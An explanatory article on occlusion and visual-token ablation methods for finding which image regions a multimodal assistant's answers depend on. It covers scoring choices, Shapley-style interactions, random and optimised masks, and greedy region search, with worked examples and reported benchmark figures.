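# Occlusion and Visual-Token Ablation: Finding What a Multimodal Assistant's Answer Depends On by Removing Parts of the Image

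## What removing part of an image can measure

Occlusion and visual-token ablation are two methods for finding out which part of an image a multimodal assistant's answer depends on. A multimodal assistant is a chatbot built on a vision-language model, which takes an image and text as input and writes text. In both methods, the experimenter removes one part of the image, asks the same question again and measures how much the answer changes. Occlusion paints over that part of the image itself, while visual-token ablation removes the corresponding vectors after the model has converted the image into a list of vectors.

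Overwriting the few vectors that cover an object usually stops a model from identifying that object, yet engineers can discard most of an image's vectors and lose little performance on many benchmarks. Whether these findings conflict depends on what each experiment removed and how the experimenters scored the answers.

Researchers used occlusion on image classifiers before multimodal assistants existed. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a classifier was identifying the object in a photograph or only using the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the photograph, ran the classifier for each position of the square, and mapped the probability of the correct label. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top label became "tennis ball", for the ball that was still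 in view. They also recorded the activity of the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer. On a picture of a car, the two measurements differed: the strongest feature responded to the text on the car, while the output was most sensitive to the wheel. The most active part of a network need not be the part its output depends on, which is a good reason to remove parts of the image instead of only inspecting activations. The maps cover only three photographs, however, so they can't show how often a classifier relies on context.

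### From pixels to visual tokens

A classifier turns a picture into one probability per label. A vision-language model has more stages, and an experimenter can intervene at any of them. LLaVA-1.5, introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is a simple example, consisting of an image encoder, a projector and a language model. It is old by now, but it is convenient for removal experiments because it is open and each of its visual tokens corresponds to one small square of the picture.

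LLaVA-1.5 first converts the image into a square of 336 by 336 pixels. Its encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, divides the square into 24 × 24 = 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels each. CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with their captions. It processes a sequence of vectors in layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention updates every vector with information from others. LLaVA-1.5 takes one vector per patch from the second-to-last of CLIP's 24 layers. The projector, a small two-layer network, then maps each of these vectors into the space of the language model's word vectors. The resulting vectors are the visual tokens. *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives the projector's input as 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers and its output as 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers. The first LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix multiplication instead of the two-layer network.

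The language model is Vicuna, whose 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). It receives the visual tokens and the question's tokens (words or pieces of words) as one sequence and writes the answer one token at a time.

Neo, Ong and colleagues explain in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) that every patch in the encoder can attend to every other patch, while a token in the language model can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. So a visual token at the position of a dog's ear may carry information from elsewhere in the picture, and other tokens may carry information about the ear. Because the question comes after the image, it doesn't change the visual tokens. The model can therefore pick out what matters for the question only at the text positions.

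Neo and colleagues describe the square image in the first step as a crop of the original picture, whereas Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, describe it as the whole picture with padding. Finding the tokens that cover a particular object requires knowing which method was used, because the object lands on different grid positions in each.

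Newer models produce different token counts. InternVL-3.5, for instance, cuts a large picture into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels and adds a shrunken copy of the whole picture. It then merges each 2-by-2 block of encoder outputs into one token, which leaves 16 × 16 = 256 tokens per tile. Six tiles and the shrunken copy make 1,792 tokens, which represent each object at least twice.

### The removal effect and its scores

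The quantity that removal experiments estimate is the removal effect, the score of an answer with the full image minus its score with a part removed:

$$\Delta_R = s(a \mid I, q) - s(a \mid I_{\setminus R}, q)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $q$ the question, $a$ the answer, and $I_{\setminus R}$ the image without region $R$. The experimenter chooses the score $s$.

A positive effect means the removed part supported the answer, and a negative effect means it counted against the answer. Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) show both in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams*. They slide a black square over exam diagrams and colour a region red if covering it lowers the model's confidence, or blue if covering it raises confidence. They summarise each question by its largest absolute effect, which discards the sign, so a question can get a high value because of one distracting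 region.

The choice of $a$ matters too. Cui and colleagues normally score the option the model picked. On one stereochemistry question, the model picked B but the correct option was C, and they drew a second map for C. The map for B shows what the wrong choice depended on, and the map for C shows which regions favoured the right one. The map for C would probably be more useful to someone trying to repair the model.

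$R$ can also be the entire picture. Cui and colleagues removed the images from 204 questions of the local exams and used accuracy as the score. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini fell by 35.8 percentage points, while that of a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, rose by 2.4. The rise is weak evidence that pictures harm small models, since 2.4 points is only about five questions. The small model's accuracy also had little room to fall, because it was 30.9% with the images and blind guessing among four options gives 25%.

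Accuracy is a coarse score. The finest-grained one in common use is the log-probability of a fixed answer. The experimenter records the answer once, with the full image, and then measures how probable exactly those words are under each altered version of the image. For an answer of several tokens the score is a sum:

$$\log P(a \mid I, q) = \sum_t \log P(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, I, q)$$

One pass through the model gives every term in this sum, because the experimenter can feed in the question and answer together instead of letting the model generate the answer. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, compared the sum for a picture and a fully blurred copy, and found that many of the terms hardly change. When asked who painted a picture, LLaVA-1.5 answered Leonardo da Vinci for the original and Vincent Van Gogh for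 the blurred copy. Yet when they scored the original answer with the blurred copy, "painting", "was" and "by" kept nearly their old probabilities. So did the later pieces of the painter's name, which the model can predict from the beginning of the name without the picture. Xing and colleagues therefore keep only the tokens whose log-probability falls by more than a threshold, and they leave out the first token, which often only determines the sentence's structure. The filtered score is more sensitive, but because it excludes the other tokens, it can't measure how much of the whole answer depended on the image.

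The share of an answer's probability that depends on the image can be small. Xing and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5 on MMVP, a set of 300 questions about images that CLIP fails to tell apart. When they blurred the entire picture, 25.3% of the answers lost less than 30% of their probability. The question alone was nearly enough to produce those answers, so a map of which regions mattered most would show only small differences.

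A log-probability can fall a long way while the answer stays the same. Suppose the question is "What animal is on the sofa?" and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.90 and "dog" 0.06. With the animal's head masked, "cat" falls to 0.55 and "dog" rises to 0.35. The removal effect, in natural logarithms, is ln 0.90 − ln 0.55 = 0.49, but the most probable answer is still "cat". If a mask instead lowers "cat" from 0.51 to 0.49 and raises "dog" from 0.49 to 0.51, the answer changes with a removal effect of only 0.04. The removal effect also depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.45 counts as much as a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 (0.69 in both cases), although a user would never notice the second.

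Other scores register only a change in what the model writes. Neo and colleagues use three of these:

- They ask "Is there a [object] in this image?" and count how often "Yes" becomes "No".
- They ask for a description and check whether the object's name still appears in it, word for word.
- For 100 images they wrote questions such as "What is on the bed?", began the model's reply with "It is a", and compared the next token.

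In each case, the count includes only objects that the model originally identified correctly. The word-for-word check is strict, since a description that switched from "dog" to "puppy" would count as a loss.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues used two question formats in one study. To measure accuracy, they had the model list every object in the picture, because yes/no questions led it to report more objects that weren't there. For a graded score, they used yes/no questions, because a model lists objects in arbitrary order, which spreads the probability over many tokens. Both choices seem right, and they imply that removal effects from different formats are hard to compare directly.

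### Where to intervene

A researcher can remove the same object at several points in the pipeline, each requiring a different level of access to the model.

| Point of intervention | What the experimenter changes | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The colours inside a region of the picture | Ability to submit an edited picture; answer probabilities for a graded score |
| Encoder input | The vectors of chosen patches before the encoder's first layer | Encoder weights and code |
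| Language-model input | Visual tokens as they leave the projector | The sequence that enters the language model |
| Later layer | The vectors at visual-token positions after a chosen layer | Activations in mid-computation |
| Attention links | Which tokens can draw on which, in chosen layers | The attention computation itself |

Pixel masking is the only one of these interventions that doesn't require access to the model's internals; the others are in practice limited to open models. Cui and colleagues note that their procedure needs only the probabilities of the answer options, so it works on any model whose interface returns them. If an interface returns only text, an experimenter can still count the answers that change and the mentions that disappear, but could not observe the 0.49 in the cat example.

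Painting over an object and overwriting its visual tokens test different things, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. Painting over a dog can alter all 576 visual tokens, because the encoder mixes information between patches. Overwriting the tokens at the dog's position leaves in place whatever the encoder has already copied from the dog to other positions. The pixel experiment therefore tests whether the answer depends on the dog being in the picture, while the token experiment tests whether it depends on the vectors at those positions.

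Inside the language model, the layer at which visual tokens are removed matters for a similar reason. By a late layer, the text tokens have had many chances to draw on the visual tokens, so removing the visual tokens there shows only whether the model still needs them. Attention knockout is more selective. It leaves the token in place and sets an entry of the attention mask to minus infinity, which makes the corresponding attention weight exactly zero. Neo and colleagues cut the links from the object's tokens to the last token of the prompt, the position from which the model predicts its answer. Schaumlöffel and colleagues cut the links from the object's tokens to every token after the image, which also prevents information about the object from reaching the last token through the words of the question.

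Unless experimenters delete tokens outright, they must replace the removed part with a baseline value, such as black pixels or an average visual token. The baseline can change the model's answer simply because such inputs were rare in its training data, an effect known as missingness bias.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A large effect from removing region $R$ shows that $R$ was necessary for the answer, at least with the rest of the image unchanged, but not that $R$ alone would have been sufficient. To test sufficiency, the experimenter removes everything except $R$ and checks whether the answer stays the same.

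*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) defines a smallest sufficient region, which alone allows a confident classification, and a smallest destroying region, whose removal prevents one. These regions can be quite different. For a photograph of a seal, the sufficient region consisted of fragments that included parts of the face with whiskers. The classifier was over 90% confident from these fragments, though a person would struggle to recognise the animal. The destroying region was much larger because it had to cover all the evidence for a seal, and the picture contained more evidence than the classifier needed.

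Redundant evidence is the main reason to be careful when interpreting small removal effects. If a picture shows two dogs and the question is whether there is a dog, either dog is sufficient, so neither is necessary. Removing one dog at a time therefore has almost no effect, even though the answer depends on the dogs. If the question is whether two cups have the same colour, each cup is necessary but not sufficient.

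InternVL-3.5 receives an image as both tiles and a shrunken copy, and the object appears in both. Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the object's tokens with an average token. Classification accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points when they did this only in the tiles, by 9.5 when they did it only in the shrunken copy, and by 50.1 when they did it in both, about three times the sum of the separate drops. Testing each view only separately would have badly underestimated how much the answers depend on the object's tokens.

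Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, turn both ideas into scores for generated text. Their sufficiency score adds up the probabilities of the chosen answer tokens when the model receives only region $R$. Their necessity score adds up one minus each of those probabilities when the model receives everything except $R$. They rank the regions of a picture by these scores and test the ranking by insertion and deletion. Insertion restores regions in ranked order, and a faster rise in probability gives a better result. Deletion removes them in that order, and a faster fall gives a better result. On captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ranking by sufficiency alone scored 0.698 on insertion (higher is better) and 0.525 on deletion (lower is better). Ranking by necessity alone scored 0.618 and 0.461. As one would expect, the sufficiency ranking did better on insertion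 and the necessity ranking did better on deletion. Ranking by the sum of the two scores reached 0.701 and 0.460, so for ordinary captions the two aims conflict less than they do in the seal example.

Chen and colleagues also warn against comparing only the full picture with no picture at all. As regions are restored one by one, the probability of a word can rise and then fall again, so it may be nearly the same at the start and end even though the picture affected it strongly in between. They prefer to track the probability at every step and add up how far it is above its lowest value. But the search that orders the regions takes ½n² + ½n runs of the model for n regions, or 2,080 runs for the 64 regions they used, and on Qwen2.5-VL-7B it took about seven minutes per caption.

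## Masking regions of the image

The hard part of masking an image is choosing which regions to cover together. A picture with 64 regions allows 2⁶⁴ different masks, about 18 billion billion, and each mask requires at least one run of the model. The simplest methods cover one region at a time, which needs few runs but fails when the evidence lies in several regions. Most later methods look for informative combinations without trying all of them.

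### Sliding a window

Cui and colleagues took the method that Zeiler and Fergus had used on classifiers and applied it to a benchmark of 473 multiple-choice questions from American chemistry olympiads. Each question has four options and one image, such as a chart, a molecular structure or a drawing of apparatus. The procedure is short:

1. Run the model on the intact image and record the option it picks, with that option's log-probability.
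2. Paint a black square of 56 by 56 pixels over one corner, run the model again and record the log-probability of the same option.
3. Subtract the second value from the first to get the removal effect for that position.
4. Move the square by 28 pixels and repeat until it has covered the whole image.

The published maps of these effects show only the 15 most influential positions, so a reader can't tell whether the sixteenth was nearly as influential as the fifteenth or had almost no effect.

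Cui and colleagues used these maps to compare direct answers with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it picks an option. They kept only the questions that the model got right both ways. On the local exams, the mean log-probability of the chosen option rose from −0.310 with direct answers to −0.072 with chain of thought, corresponding to probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.93. The occlusion effects were large and sharply peaked with direct answers, but spread more evenly over several regions with chain of thought. On a stereochemistry question, the map for the direct answer centred on one methyl group, while the map for the reasoned answer included several of the groups around the stereogenic centre, whose arrangement determines the answer. Cui and colleagues conclude that chain of thought moves the model from matching one local cue to comparing the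 options.

That may be right, but part of the difference could come from the score. Suppose a mask lowers the log-odds of the chosen option by 1. If the option's probability started at 0.73, it falls to 0.50 and the removal effect is 0.38. If it started at 0.93, it falls to 0.83 and the effect is only 0.11. The same disturbance looks about a third as large in the more confident model. The result also depends on whether the model writes new reasoning for each masked image. If the experimenter keeps the old reasoning in the prompt, the model can read the answer from it, and no mask will have much effect.

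For models that reason in writing, it therefore helps to examine the reasoning as well as the answer. *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (2025) masks a region and checks whether the answer changes, which reasoning steps change, and whether the model still describes the hidden content. One question was what type of container was hanging from a fishing hook. Masking disrupted every model's reasoning, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 90B also referred to things that were no longer visible, which a drop in the answer's probability would not have revealed.

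### Window size and cost

On a 336 × 336 pixel picture, a 56-pixel window with a stride of 28 fits in (336 − 56)/28 + 1 = 11 positions along each side. The map therefore takes 11 × 11 = 121 runs, plus one for the intact picture. Halving both the window and the stride gives 23 × 23 = 529 runs. The olympiad images are larger, averaging 1,234 × 630 pixels for the local exams, and at that size the original window and stride give 43 × 21 = 903 positions. If one run takes a tenth of a second, mapping with the original window takes about 12 seconds for the small picture and a minute and a half for the olympiad image.

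Masking one pixel at a time would give the most detailed map, but it would take 112,896 runs for the small picture. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which compares explanation methods for image classifiers, gives a time of up to several hours per image for this method. It describes masking squares of 5 by 5 or 10 by 10 pixels as the usual compromise, which divides the number of runs by about 25 or 100 but makes the map coarser.

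The size of the window also determines what the map can show. A 56-pixel window with a stride of 28 covers a decisive detail only a few pixels wide, such as a minus sign on a chart, at four overlapping positions. Together these positions span 84 by 84 pixels, so the detail appears as a blob that includes its neighbours. But if a dog fills a square 200 pixels across, the same window never hides more than 8% of it. The model can recognise the dog from the rest every time, so the map may stay almost blank over the object the answer depends on.

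Resizing also affects how much content a window removes. Cui and colleagues kept the images at their original resolution and left any shrinking to each model's preprocessing. If a model shrinks a picture from 1,234 to 336 pixels in width, a 56-pixel window becomes about 15 pixels wide, roughly one patch in LLaVA-1.5. In a picture that is already 336 pixels wide, the same window covers 16 patches. Maps of differently sized pictures can therefore look alike even though the windows removed very different amounts of content.

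### Why removing one region at a time fails

A better window size doesn't help when separate regions contain the same evidence. In the two examples from the discussion of necessity, the score could be the probability of the correct answer. If the image shows two dogs and the question is "Is there a dog?", the score might be 0.1 with neither dog visible and 0.9 with one or both visible. If the image shows two cups and the question is whether they have the same colour, the score might be 0.9 with both cups visible and 0.1 otherwise.

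| | Two dogs, either suffices | Two cups, both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither / one / both | 0.1 / 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.9 |
| Effect of removing one from the full picture | 0 | 0.8 |
| Effect of adding one to the empty picture | 0.8 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Interaction between the two | −0.8 | +0.8 |

Removing one region at a time misses the dogs, while adding one region at a time to an empty picture finds the dogs but misses the cups. An experimenter who runs only one of these tests will sometimes conclude that the decisive regions don't matter.

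The Shapley value avoids both errors. It comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are regions and the payoff is the score. Imagine revealing the regions one by one in random order and noting how much the score rises when region $i$ appears. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average rise over all orders:

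$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ regions, $S$ is a set of regions that doesn't contain $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the regions in $S$ are visible. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in $S$ come before $i$. With two dogs there are two orders, and the left dog raises the score by 0.8 when it comes first and by 0 when it comes second, an average of 0.4. For a cup, a region raises the score by 0 when it comes first and by 0.8 when it comes second, so the average is again 0.4. In each case the values of the two regions add up to 0.8, the difference in score between the full and the empty picture.

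The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so they cannot distinguish two regions that duplicate each other from two that are both needed. The interaction between the regions makes this distinction. It is the score with both regions, minus the scores with each alone, plus the score with neither, which gives −0.8 for the dogs and +0.8 for the cups. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) assigns values of this kind to single tokens and to pairs, in encoders that measure how well an image and a text match. It uses Banzhaf values, which are related to Shapley values but in their basic form give every combination of the other tokens the same weight.

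Removing one region from the full picture and adding one to the empty picture is enough to test two regions, but not three. Suppose a picture shows three dogs and the question is whether there is more than one. Removing one dog doesn't change the answer, because two remain, and neither does adding one dog to an empty picture, because one isn't enough. Only a test that hides or shows two dogs together finds any effect. The Shapley value splits the 0.8 difference between the full and empty pictures equally among the dogs, so each gets about 0.27.

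### Shapley values with few players

An exact Shapley value requires the score of every combination of players, so it is only practical when there are few players. One way to limit that number is to treat whole objects as players. Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, uses one model to detect the objects in a picture and another to outline them. PixelSHAP then masks combinations of objects and gives the vision-language model the same prompt each time. Even ten objects give 1,024 combinations, so the method masks each object alone and then adds a random sample of combinations.

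PixelSHAP scores the new answer by its similarity to the original. It converts both texts into vectors with a separate model and takes the cosine of the angle between them. Since this needs only the text of the answers, PixelSHAP works on commercial assistants that don't return probabilities. However, rewording that doesn't change the meaning also lowers the score.

To test the method, Goldshmidt had GPT-4o look at photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with annotated objects, and write a question about one object in each. A result counted as correct if PixelSHAP ranked that object highest. This happened in 67.5% of cases for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 60.6% for GPT-4o, 52.7% for Llama 3.2 11B and 49.8% for LLaVA-1.5, all above the 37.5% achieved by always choosing the object nearest the centre. But the test compares the ranking with the object the question is about, so a model that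 guessed from the background would score badly even if PixelSHAP had explained it perfectly. Goldshmidt takes the higher scores of the two commercial models as a sign that they attend more precisely to relevant objects, but the scores could also differ because the method works better on some models than on others.

The results depended on the shape of the mask. A mask that follows the object's outline exactly leaves a silhouette, from which a model may still recognise the object. A rectangle around the object removes the silhouette but often covers part of a neighbouring object. A rectangle that leaves neighbouring objects visible worked best. For GPT-4o, the target ranked first in 57.6% of cases with the outline mask, 53.2% with the plain rectangle and 60.6% with the rectangle that left neighbours visible. The plain rectangle changed GPT-4o's answers the most, presumably because it hid more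 of the picture, even though the target ranked first least often with it, so a bigger change in the answer does not indicate a better mask.

Goldshmidt justifies starting with single-object removals by citing a 92% correlation between single-removal scores and exact Shapley values, a figure that comes from TokenSHAP, a related method for text prompts. It probably overstates how well single removals work on a picture with two similar dogs, where they give a score of 0 but the Shapley value is 0.4.

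With only two players, the calculation is exact and takes few runs. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, make the image one player and the text of the prompt the other, to estimate how much of a response each accounts for. They measure the drop $D$ in the log-probability of the response when they mask the image, the text, or both, and calculate the image's share as

$$\phi_{\text{image}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_{\text{image}} + D_{\text{both}} - D_{\text{text}}\right)$$

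The same formula gives the right values for the dogs, ½(0 + 0.8 − 0) = 0.4, and for the cups, ½(0.8 + 0.8 − 0.8) = 0.4. Yuan and colleagues mask tokens instead of pixels and use the result to put image and text tokens on a common scale, because other attribution methods tended to rank option letters and punctuation above the relevant parts of the picture. The correction slightly improved the scores they got when they removed tokens in ranked order. The area under the deletion curve fell from 0.200 to 0.187 (lower is better), and the insertion score rose from 0.602 to 0.610.

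### Averaging random masks

When a picture has too many regions for exact values, one can sample combinations at random. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko published the classic version, RISE, in 2018 for image classifiers. RISE hides random parts of the picture, records the score for each mask, and gives every pixel the average score of the masks that left it visible:

$$H(p) = \frac{1}{N\,\bar{m}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s(a \mid I \odot M_i, q)\, M_i(p)$$

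Here $M_i(p)$ is 1 if mask $i$ keeps pixel $p$ and 0 if it hides it, $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\bar{m}$ is the average share of the image that the masks keep. The original formula has a class label instead of the question $q$ and answer $a$.

For the two dogs, suppose each mask keeps each region with probability one half. The score is 0.9 whenever the left dog is visible, so the left dog's average is 0.9. Among the masks that keep a given patch of background, three quarters also keep at least one dog, so the patch's average is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Each dog has a higher average than the background, although removing either dog alone would not have changed the score. One can also subtract the average score of the masks that hide the left dog, which is 0.5, from the average of those that keep it. The difference of 0.4 is the dog's Banzhaf value, which equals the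 Shapley value when there are two players.

The drawback is that the averages are noisy. With 100 masks, the random error in the average for a background region is about 0.05. That is small compared with the gap of 0.2 between dogs and background, but it would hide the gap in a picture where thirty regions each contribute a little. RISE also influenced how researchers evaluate other maps, and most of the studies here use insertion and deletion tests based on it.

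### Optimising the mask

If the model's code and weights are available, gradients can replace random sampling. A gradient indicates how the score would respond to a slight change in each value of the mask, so an algorithm can adjust the whole mask at once. Xing and colleagues start from iGOS++, a method of this type for classifiers. Their mask $M$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 keeps the original picture $I$ and 0 replaces it with a baseline picture $\tilde{I}$, normally a fully blurred copy. They look for the mask that minimises

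$$f\big(I \odot M + \tilde{I} \odot (1-M)\big) - f\big(I \odot (1-M) + \tilde{I} \odot M\big) + g(M)$$

In the first term, which corresponds to necessity, the mask blurs a region and the score should fall. In the second, which corresponds to sufficiency, the mask blurs everything except that region and the score should stay high. The penalty $g$ keeps the region small and its edges smooth. It also includes a term that makes the search less likely to get stuck in a poor solution and fades as the search proceeds.

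The score $f$ is the filtered log-probability described earlier, which counts only the answer tokens that depend on the picture. Using LLaVA-1.5, Xing and colleagues compared this selection of tokens with keywords from a standard tagging tool and with the whole sentence. On MMStar, 1,500 questions that most models can't answer without the picture, the insertion score was 0.953 with the selected tokens, 0.931 with the keywords and 0.906 with the whole sentence. On CV-Bench, another set of questions about images, the whole sentence did as well as the selected tokens (0.967 against 0.965). The selection is a sensible default, but its advantage depends on the questions.

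They also varied the baseline picture:

| Baseline picture | MMVP deletion / insertion | MMStar deletion / insertion | CV-Bench deletion / insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred copy | 0.366 / 0.811 | 0.292 / 0.953 | 0.402 / 0.965 |
| All zeros | 0.407 / 0.644 | 0.317 / 0.805 | 0.403 / 0.837 |
| Random noise | 0.381 / 0.696 | 0.295 / 0.838 | 0.392 / 0.884 |

The baselines differ little on deletion, but the blurred copy scores much better on insertion. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the blurred copy looking more like a natural image, which makes it less likely to disturb the model. However, they normalise the scores using the model's output on the original and baseline images, so if each variant was tested with its own baseline, the variants' scores are not quite on the same scale. Either way, the choice of baseline clearly changes the map, and a study that doesn't report it is hard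 to interpret.

On MMVP, the optimised masks reached an insertion score of 0.811 on LLaVA-1.5, against 0.441 for Grad-CAM, a popular method that derives a map from gradients without masking anything. This comparison favours the masks, because the optimisation directly targets deletion and insertion while Grad-CAM does not. The masks' score also depends on the settings, and it fell to 0.705 when Xing and colleagues made the fading penalty ten times stronger.

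In their maps, changing the size of the language model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in one family, had little visible effect on the important regions, but changing the image encoder shifted them. The effect of the encoder was statistically significant (p = 0.0008), while that of language-model size was not (p = 0.121). The regions also differed greatly from where people look when they answer the same kind of question. For LLaVA-1.5, the rank correlation with human attention was −0.20. How plausible a map looks to a person may therefore be a poor guide to whether it describes the model correctly.

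These results apply only to answers that depend on the picture. Xing and colleagues discarded questions for which the tested models gave similar probabilities with and without visual information, leaving 35% of MMVP, 47% of MMStar and 34% of CV-Bench. They did this because the optimiser cannot work without a difference between the two probabilities.

### Greedy search

Chen and colleagues search for combinations without gradients. Their method, EAGLE, cuts the picture into 64 superpixels, which are irregular regions of similar colour. It scores every region on its own and keeps the best one. Then it tries adding each of the remaining regions to the one it has kept, retains the best pair, and continues until it has ranked all 64. The objective for a set of regions $S$ is the sum of the sufficiency and necessity scores described earlier, which for an answer of one token is

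$$F(S) = P(a \mid S) + \big(1 - P(a \mid V \setminus S)\big)$$

where $V$ is the set of all regions.

The sum works well for the two-region examples. One dog alone gives 0.9, and the picture without it also gives 0.9, so $F$ = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. One cup alone gives 0.1, and the picture without it also gives 0.1, so $F$ = 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0. A piece of background gives $F$ = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 in both pictures, so the search picks a dog or a cup at the first step. With sufficiency alone, a single cup would score no higher than the background.

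The search can still fail with the three dogs. One dog alone scores 0.1, and the picture without it scores 0.9, so $F$ is 0.2, the same as for background, and doesn't favor choosing a dog first. In practice the scores are rarely exactly tied, but a weak or misleading difference at the first step can still make the search choose the wrong region, which it never removes.

On image captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an adaptation of Xing and colleagues' method reached an insertion score of 0.560 and a deletion score of 0.507, against EAGLE's 0.701 and 0.460. EAGLE's lead was much smaller on the MMVP questions, where its insertion score was 0.782 against 0.739. Chen and colleagues say the lead was smaller because much of an answer follows from language and reasoning instead of the picture. These scores favour EAGLE because it optimises quantities very close to the ones in the test.

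Chen and colleagues ran a more independent check, using words in LLaVA-1.5's captions that name an object. They tested whether the strongest point of the map lay inside the object's outline. It did in 77.9% of cases for EAGLE and 55.8% for the optimised masks. This is stronger evidence that EAGLE finds the right place, provided LLaVA-1.5 did use the object when naming it.

Finer regions helped only slightly. Increasing the number of regions from 36 to 64 raised the insertion score from 0.687 to 0.701 and hardly changed the deletion score (0.459 and 0.460). It also increased the number of candidate sets from 666 to 2,080, so a researcher with many pictures could reasonably use 36 regions.

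EAGLE can also look for regions that cause errors. When a model wrongly answers "yes" when asked whether an object is present, Chen and colleagues search for the regions that support "no" and remove the regions that prevent that answer. In one picture, InternVL-3.5 missed a spoon partly hidden behind a fork, but recognised it after they masked the head of the fork. In another, LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard that wasn't there, and the search pointed to a surfboard.

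Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, argue that such uses require a small set of regions rather than a complete ranking, and that the best small set need not be the beginning of a greedy ranking. Their method, TRACE, samples masks with a fixed number of regions, keeps the highest-scoring ones, makes their regions more likely to be sampled in the next round, and repeats. It resembles RISE, but uses earlier scores to improve its sampling. In the example with three dogs, a mask that shows any two of them scores 0.9, so the search doesn't have to find them one at a time. TRACE returns the best mask it has tried, but a better one may exist.

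On RePOPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about objects in pictures, a single TRACE mask corrected 94.4% of the cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 96.0% for LLaVA-1.5. These high rates don't prove that the masked content caused the errors, because a search through many masks may find one that changes a yes/no answer for some other reason, such as the unfamiliar look of a masked picture. It would be useful to compare these rates with how often an equally long search can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

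### What the methods cost in practice

The methods need different access to the model, and their running times on LLaVA-1.5 differ by more than a factor of ten.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Cost per picture on LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window, 56 pixels, stride 28 | Answer probabilities | 121 masked runs |
| PixelSHAP, Goldshmidt | Text of the answers | 15 to 17 seconds |
| Optimised mask, Xing and colleagues | Gradients | 34.8 seconds, 92.9 GB of memory |
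| Greedy search, Chen and colleagues | Answer probabilities | 252.6 seconds, 15.4 GB of memory |

The last two rows come from the same test, in which Chen and colleagues ran both methods on MMVP. Xing and colleagues report only 7.4 seconds for their own version, or 19.1 if they optimise separate masks for deletion and insertion, so running times depend heavily on the implementation and hardware. The difference in memory is more basic, because calculating a gradient requires storing the whole model's intermediate results, while a masked run can discard them as it goes.

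The greedy search is slow because the number of candidate sets grows with the square of the number of regions. Gu and colleagues point out that a combined objective also needs two evaluations for each set, one of the chosen regions and one of the rest, which makes 4,160 runs for 64 regions if no results are reused. They therefore use sufficiency alone in their main experiments, which halves the number of runs but brings back the problem with the cups. Their second method, CoPAIR, partly solves that problem. It merges neighbouring regions into larger groups and tests the most promising groups in pairs before the fine search begins. This way it can find two regions that only work together, as long as each one's group does well enough on its own to be paired.

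## Deleting, zeroing and mean-replacing visual tokens

Once the projector has turned a picture into visual tokens, an experimenter can remove an object without painting over part of the picture. The object tokens are those whose grid positions overlap the object's outline. The experimenter can delete them, or overwrite them with zeros or with an average visual token. Each operation changes the language model's computation differently, and some of the changes are unrelated to the object.

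### One attention step

In every layer, the language model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update token $m$, it compares the query of $m$ with the key of every token $n$ up to and including $m$. Each comparison gives a number, the logit $z_{mn}$. The model turns the logits into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted sum of the values:

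$$\alpha_{mn} = \frac{e^{z_{mn}}}{\sum_{j \le m} e^{z_{mj}}}, \qquad o_m = \sum_{n \le m} \alpha_{mn} v_n$$

The layer multiplies the result by one more matrix and adds the product to the vector of token $m$. Each layer has many attention heads, which run this calculation in parallel with different matrices.

Suppose a text token attends to only two visual tokens, an object token with logit 2 and a background token with logit 1. Since e² = 7.39 and e¹ = 2.72, their attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Each token's value has two numbers, where the first measures evidence of the object and the second represents something all visual tokens share. The object's value is (4, 2) and the background's is (0, 2). The average token has logit 0.5 and value (0.1, 2).

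| Operation | Weight at the object's position | Weight on the background | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.27 | (2.92, 2.00) |
| Deletion | none | 1.00 | (0, 2.00) |
| Zeroing | 0.27, on an empty value | 0.73 | (0, 1.46) |
| Mean replacement | 0.38 | 0.62 | (0.04, 2.00) |

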